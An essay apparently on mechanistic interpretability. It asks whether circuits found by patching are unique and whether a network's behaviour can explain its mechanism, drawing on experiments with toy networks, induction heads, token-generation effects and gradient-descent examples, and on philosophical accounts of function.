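Suppose we have recorded these activations and want to know which logical operation turns h1 and h2 into the output. There are 16 possible operations on two binary values. Two of them, "or" and "exclusive or", fit because h1 and h2 are never both 1. If we can also choose which of a hidden unit's two values to call 1, each unit doubles the count, giving 8 descriptions of the same two mechanisms. The count therefore depends partly on which relabellings we treat as different.

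Patching rules out one of the two mechanisms. Copying h1 from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1) makes both units 1. The network then outputs 1 if it uses "or" and 0 if it uses "exclusive or".

The LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?" applies more elaborate tests to a network trained on the same function. The network has two hidden layers of two units each, and the researchers listed its subcircuits, each defined by the units and connections it keeps. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the best, numbered 34 and 44, were still hard to tell apart when the researchers added noise to the inputs or made the inputs much larger.

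The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats a subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment. It copies activations between a clean run and a corrupted one in four ways:

| Activations copied | Into | A good subcircuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the subcircuit's, from the clean run | the corrupted run | restores the right output | several subcircuits score perfectly |
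| the subcircuit's, from the corrupted run | the clean run | destroys the right output | several subcircuits score perfectly |
| the environment's, from the clean run | the corrupted run | leaves the output wrong | number 34 scores highest |
| the environment's, from the corrupted run | the clean run | leaves the output right | number 34 scores highest |

Interventions on the units in a subcircuit did not single it out here, but interventions on what it leaves out did. This seems sensible, because calling a circuit *the* circuit is partly a claim that nothing else matters. The result comes from one tiny network and four inputs, so it doesn't show that the same tests would find a unique subcircuit elsewhere.

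They did not find one for the connections. Number 34 has several versions with the same units but different connections, and some of these versions are not contained in one another. All of the top versions scored the same. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* suggests that methods which work on activations may have reached their limit, and proposes studying the weights next.

That may be too pessimistic. If we replace a unit's activation, the new value travels along all of its connections, so it is no surprise that such tests can't distinguish them. Path patching, which changes only chosen connections, might distinguish them. In the self-published manuscript *ScrubID*, Uyar (2026) makes the general claim that whether a circuit is unique depends on the family of interventions a researcher allows.

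### Does it matter that several candidates fit?

An explanation clearly doesn't need to be unique to be useful when the alternatives are compatible with it. "The network adds up its inputs and doubles the sum" and a list of the network's weights can both be true, since the first describes the second in less detail. When explanations are incompatible, their usefulness depends on the researcher's purpose. If she only wants to predict ordinary outputs, she can use either "or" or "exclusive or" for the network above, but if she plans to edit the hidden units, one of them will mislead her.

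Others would choose among the candidates by simplicity. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in their experiments. Before training, a perfect fit to the 410-million-parameter model took a non-linear map with eight layers. As training went on, simpler maps became enough, until only one or two layers were needed. We may therefore learn a good deal about a network from the complexity of the simplest map that works, even where we learn nothing from the existence of a map. However, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

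Generalisation to new inputs seems to be the better test. The map for the small network contained answers for four inputs and would be useless for a fifth. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction in their proof to extreme overfitting, and say the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. In the main experiments, where training and test sentences could share names, their maps did work on new sentences, so the difficulty of the test depends on what is new about the inputs.

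If a map generalises to truly new inputs, it must either rely on a regularity in the network or have learned the task itself. Training the same map on an untrained network would help to tell which, because any success there must come mostly from the map.

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing among the candidates by asking whether two models share an interpretation, without saying what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. We could then treat a large family of descriptions as one explanation.

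Their test for this, Congruity, makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. In every round it takes two variants of each model and checks whether they are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the other model. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Each round contains two checks, one per model, and a passed check counts as 1:

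score = 1 − |average number of passed checks per round − 1|

If the models share an interpretation, a variant of one should be no closer to its sibling than to the other model. Each check then succeeds about half the time, so the average and the score are both about 1. If the siblings are always closer, the average is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on models that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count its elements, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. They also tested the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the indirect object task. Earlier studies of this task had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models.

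| Models compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| the four sorting solutions with one another | 0.43 |
| sorting solutions with counting solutions | 0.01 |
| models within each language model family | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| GPT-2 models with Pythia models | 0.13 |

The sorting and counting models have almost the same input-output function, so a score of 0.01 must come from something other than their behaviour. This is the best evidence here that comparing activations can detect the mechanism. The language model results are less clear, since two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

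The test still has some of the earlier problems. For the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know the circuit in advance to alter what lies outside it, and the circuit may not be unique. Their measure of closeness also allows only linear maps, which again needs a justification. And because sharing an interpretation is a symmetric relation, the test can group mechanisms but can't show that any of them explains the behaviour.

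### Which mechanism, and which direction?

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Suppose we can see a flagpole's 17.3 m shadow but not the pole or the sun. The pole might be 10 m tall with the sun at 30°, or 17.3 m tall with the sun at 45°. We don't know which, but in both cases the pole's height and the sun's angle explain the shadow's length, not the other way around.

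In most of the results from exhaustive searches, the competing candidates run in the same direction. "Or" and "exclusive or" both run from the hidden units to the output, and subcircuits 34 and 44 both run from input to output. A researcher who can't choose between two such candidates still knows the direction of explanation for any single output.

Underdetermination affects the direction only when the behaviour guarantees the fit. We can see this by changing the mechanism and the function separately and counting how many of the 16 comparisons the late-comparison algorithm passes:

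| Network | Unrestricted map | Copying one unit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| compares the inputs before the hidden layer | 16 | 8 |
| stores x1 in h1 and x2 in h2, and compares them afterwards | 16 | 16 |
| like the first, but reports whether the inputs differ | 12 | 8 |

The first two networks have the same function but different mechanisms. An unrestricted map gives both a perfect score, and the score falls only when the function changes. If "the network implements this algorithm" means only that some map fits, then the network's function explains why the claim is true, and the claim cannot explain the function. The direction of explanation is reversed here, but the function explains only a description that anyone could have fitted, not the weights and units.

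Copying single units gives different scores for the first two networks, so this score does depend on the mechanism. This suggests a check that should appeal to interventionists, in which we change the mechanism while holding the function fixed and see whether the fit changes. Sun and Toneva's 600 models nearly meet this condition. An untrained network is a weaker comparison because both its function and its mechanism differ from the trained network's.

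## Cases in which behaviour explains mechanism: text generation and training

During text generation and training, a network's output can explain something inside the network. In the patching experiments, overwriting the output never changed the hidden units, because researchers followed the computation for only one forward pass. A language model makes many passes to write a paragraph, and each later pass takes in the tokens that earlier passes produced. In training, the error in an output changes the network's weights.

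### How a generated token changes later activations

A language model writes one token at a time. It adds each token to the text so far, and the next pass starts from the longer text. We can build a tiny generator with one hidden unit, which copies the latest token, and a rule that outputs the opposite:

h(n) = token(n − 1), token(n) = 1 − h(n)

Let the prompt be a single 0:

| Manipulation | h(1) | token(1) | h(2) | token(2) |
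|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| replace token(1) with 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the first generated token changes the hidden unit's activation at step 2, h(2), but not at step 1, h(1). So h(1) explains token(1), which in turn explains h(2). This is a chain, like the one in which a room's temperature affects its heating and the heating affects the later temperature. It sounds circular if we drop the step numbers and say that "the activation explains the token and the token explains the activation".

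Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, ran this experiment on five language models. They inserted either a right or a wrong answer to the first step of multi-step arithmetic problems, and kept the question and the prompt for the next step the same. They then trained a probe at each layer to detect from the activations whether the inserted answer was right or wrong. Each probe's score is the probability that it rates a random text with an error above a random text without one, so guessing scores 0.5.

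The last token was the same in both versions, so before the first layer the probe scored exactly 0.500 there. One layer later the score had risen by 0.38 to 0.41, and the difference it detected must have come from the earlier answer. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.98 for every model. The highest score, 0.997, came from averaging the activations over the whole text. That average includes the altered answer, so the last-token scores are better evidence that the answer affected later activations.

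Goel and colleagues used answers generated from a template rather than by the model. Later activations depend on which tokens are in the text, not on where they came from, so this matters less than it might seem. But a model's own mistakes may differ from those in the template answers, so the numbers may not apply to mistakes the model makes itself.

The effect can also reach later text. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to write out long multiplication and then changed single numbers in its working. In 8493 × 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model then wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry implies. Some changes had less effect. When the model multiplied 7967 by 1000, it seemed to copy 7967 without using the altered carry. A token explains later computation only if later passes use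 it. Goel and colleagues likewise found that their probe, which detected the wrong answer well, was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

A token can have an effect without carrying relevant information. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a model to describe a scene from its caption and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer. The model's activations moved sharply towards an image model's representation of the scene before the answer had mentioned anything in the scene.

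Small differences between runs can grow quickly once they change a token. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compares runs that differed only in how many texts the computer processed at once, which slightly changes the rounding. For all three prompts tested, the runs chose different tokens within 4 to 14 steps, after which 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. The same rounding differences never changed a confident answer when the model classified a text in a single pass. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. The activations in the original and altered runs stayed close while the tokens agreed and jumped apart once a token differed.

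A replaced token can affect later activations directly or through the tokens it leads the model to write next. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes how to separate these routes by replacing the first token of a model's reasoning, keeping the next 50 to 200 tokens unchanged, and measuring how long the model continues. On either route, an output explains only later activations and not the weights, which don't change as the model writes.

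### How an output changes the next weight

Weights do change during training. Take a model with one weight, y = w·x, and train it on the input x = 1 with the target 2. The squared error is (y − 2)², and its slope with respect to w is 2·(y − 2)·x. Gradient descent moves the weight against this slope. With a step size of 0.25, the rule is:

next w = w − 0.25·2·(y − 2)·x = w − 0.5·(y − 2)

| Step | w | y | Squared error | Change in w |
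|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.0625 | +0.125 |

Suppose that at step 1 we overwrite the output with 2 before the computer works out the error. The error is then 0, and the weight at step 2 is 1 instead of 1.5. The weight at step 1 doesn't change. So the output at step 1 explains the weight at step 2, which explains the output at step 2, which explains the weight at step 3. (Each weight also contributes directly to the next one, because the rule adds a correction to it.)

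The target also explains the weights, but it is a number that somebody chose before training, not an output of the model. The model never outputs exactly 2, the target value, because each training step halves the remaining gap between the output and the target. The target has the same role as the owner's wish in van Fraassen's story of the tower.

### Training experiments on induction heads

A real network has too many weights to follow by hand, but researchers can change the training and see whether a particular circuit forms. They have done this most often with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head attends to the token after the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely.

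In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the heads appeared after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team also changed the models' design to affect when the heads form, and the improvement came earlier in models with more than one layer. That experiment intervened on the mechanism and measured the effect on behaviour. More recent experiments test the reverse direction by changing how much particular errors count.

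Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained a model with 3 million parameters and multiplied the error on selected tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Most of the selected tokens completed a repeated pattern. Induction heads hardly formed when the multiplier was 0. When it was 4, the heads formed sooner, and there were often three instead of the usual one or two.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) similarly altered the training of a billion-parameter model. They ignored the error on tokens that copying from an earlier repetition would have predicted correctly, which made up 31.7% of the training text. After ordinary training, 12 of the model's 128 attention heads scored above 80% on a test of whether they attend to the right earlier position, compared with only 1 after the altered training.

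Losing almost a third of the errors might have been enough to cause this. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained another model in which they ignored the same number of errors, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps they asked each model to continue random sequences that it had already seen once:

| Errors ignored in training | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| none | 93.7% |
| a random selection | 93.5% |
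| those that copying would have avoided | 13.3% |

The main results come from one training run of each kind, but the gap is very large. The design is close to the intervention on the one-weight model. In training, the language model still read the repeated text and made predictions about it, but its errors there no longer changed the weights. Deleting the repeated text would have been a less precise test, because it would also have changed what the model read before making its other predictions.

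The random starting weights seem to help explain which heads become induction heads, even if the errors explain why any do. Şahin and colleagues copied one layer's activations from a partly trained model into an untrained one, and the highest score for looking back rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded were among the best at looking back in the fully trained model.

Some training examples explain when a circuit forms but not whether it forms. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which examples do most to promote induction heads in four small Pythia models, then used these estimates to choose up to 10% of the training examples to ignore or duplicate. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive code or markup. Ignoring the chosen examples delayed the heads and duplicating them made the heads form earlier, while ignoring random examples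 had almost no effect. The heads ended up about equally strong in every case. These results suggest that the examples were necessary only for the circuit to form on time, although Chen and colleagues call them necessary for the circuit itself. Whether the heads form at all seems to depend on broader properties of the data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) identifies two such properties, how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second.

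### Two algorithms with the same perfect score

Training data can also determine which mechanism a network learns when different mechanisms would give the same answers on all of that data. Wang and Murfet trained networks to judge whether parentheses are properly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of parenthesis, and its answers to the omitted sequences show which it does.

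Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data and 100 on each of two altered versions. The original networks got an average of 31% of the omitted sequences right. Adding sequences that would be properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses reduced this to 0.4%, so practically every network counted parentheses instead of checking their nesting. Adding sequences with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, many of them badly out of order, raised it to 49.7%. Wang and Murfet had predicted that this second change would work by making counting a less favourable solution, but it mainly made checking the nesting more favourable.

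Both algorithms give the same answers to all the added sequences. A network's final answers to its training examples therefore can't explain why it has one algorithm rather than the other. The explanation has to include the errors the network made on the added sequences earlier in training, because the sequences could affect the weights only through those errors.

### Is a circuit there because of what it did?

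Biologists say that hearts are there to pump blood, which looks like explaining a part by its effect. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright took this literally, proposing that a part has a function if it is there because it does something, and it does that thing as a result of being there. Ruth Millikan later based functions on a history of reproduction. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that, on her view, this history determines a device's function even when the device fails to perform it. Such theories, called selected-effects accounts, avoid circularity because the pumping of earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce, which explains why later animals have hearts.

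*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the account to language models, so that the function of a set of weights depends on how it helped reduce error in training. The difficulty is that natural selection works on many varied individuals, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. In the one-weight model, no weight of 1.5 existed before step 2, so nothing it had done could explain why it appeared. It appeared because a weight of 1 gave too small an output. Induction heads likewise begin to form because the network fails to predict repeated text, not because it already copies well.

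This objection is weaker than it seems, because natural selection doesn't explain why a useful variant first appeared either, only why it lasted and spread. So we should ask whether weights stay in a network because of what they do.

Weights sometimes persist because of their effects. Many researchers train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose we add a decay of 10% per step to the one-weight model. The weight then settles at about 1.67, where the correction from the error exactly offsets the shrinkage. A second weight attached to an input that is always 0 never affects the output, so it gets no correction and shrinks from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 and eventually to almost 0. The first weight is still there because of its effect on earlier outputs. This fits Wright's formula quite well, but it fits Millikan's account less well because nothing has reproduced.

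Selection is more literal if a developer trains 100 networks and releases the one that does best on a test. This would explain why the released network checks nesting, for example, but not how it came to do so. Gradient descent explains both, so in this respect it supports a stronger claim about the individual network than selection does.

Even so, we can't determine a circuit's function from the finished network alone. One head in the altered model of Şahin and colleagues scored above 80% for looking back at repeated text, although training did not penalise any of the errors that copying could have avoided. Of the ten heads in that model that were best at looking back, six made the repeated token less likely. Usefulness for copying is probably not what kept these heads in the network.

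### Why current behaviour does not explain the current mechanism

Overwriting an output during training changes only later weights, and overwriting one after training changes no weights. Overwriting a token during text generation can change later activations, but not the ones that produced that token.

These cases also concern particular outputs rather than the whole input-output function, which an experimenter still can't change without changing the weights. So interventions can show that a network's earlier outputs on the training examples explain its later weights, but they can't show that its earlier input-output function explains them.

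Most of a network's behaviour never influenced its weights. The networks that judged parentheses received sequences like "))((" only after training, so their answers to these sequences could not have affected the weights. Explanation therefore runs only from the algorithm to those answers. The same holds for anything a language model writes in response to a prompt unlike those in its training.

Finally, a mechanism can explain a behaviour without such a history. Suppose a random number generator sets the weight of a new model to 1.75. On the input 1 it outputs 1.75, exactly like the trained model at step 3, because both models multiply the input by the weight. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that a creature with no history of selection would have no functions on a selected-effects account, and regards this as arguably a bad result. The constitutive explanation avoids this problem because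 it cites only the weight and the input. The two models acquired the weight differently, and earlier outputs help explain its value only in the trained model.
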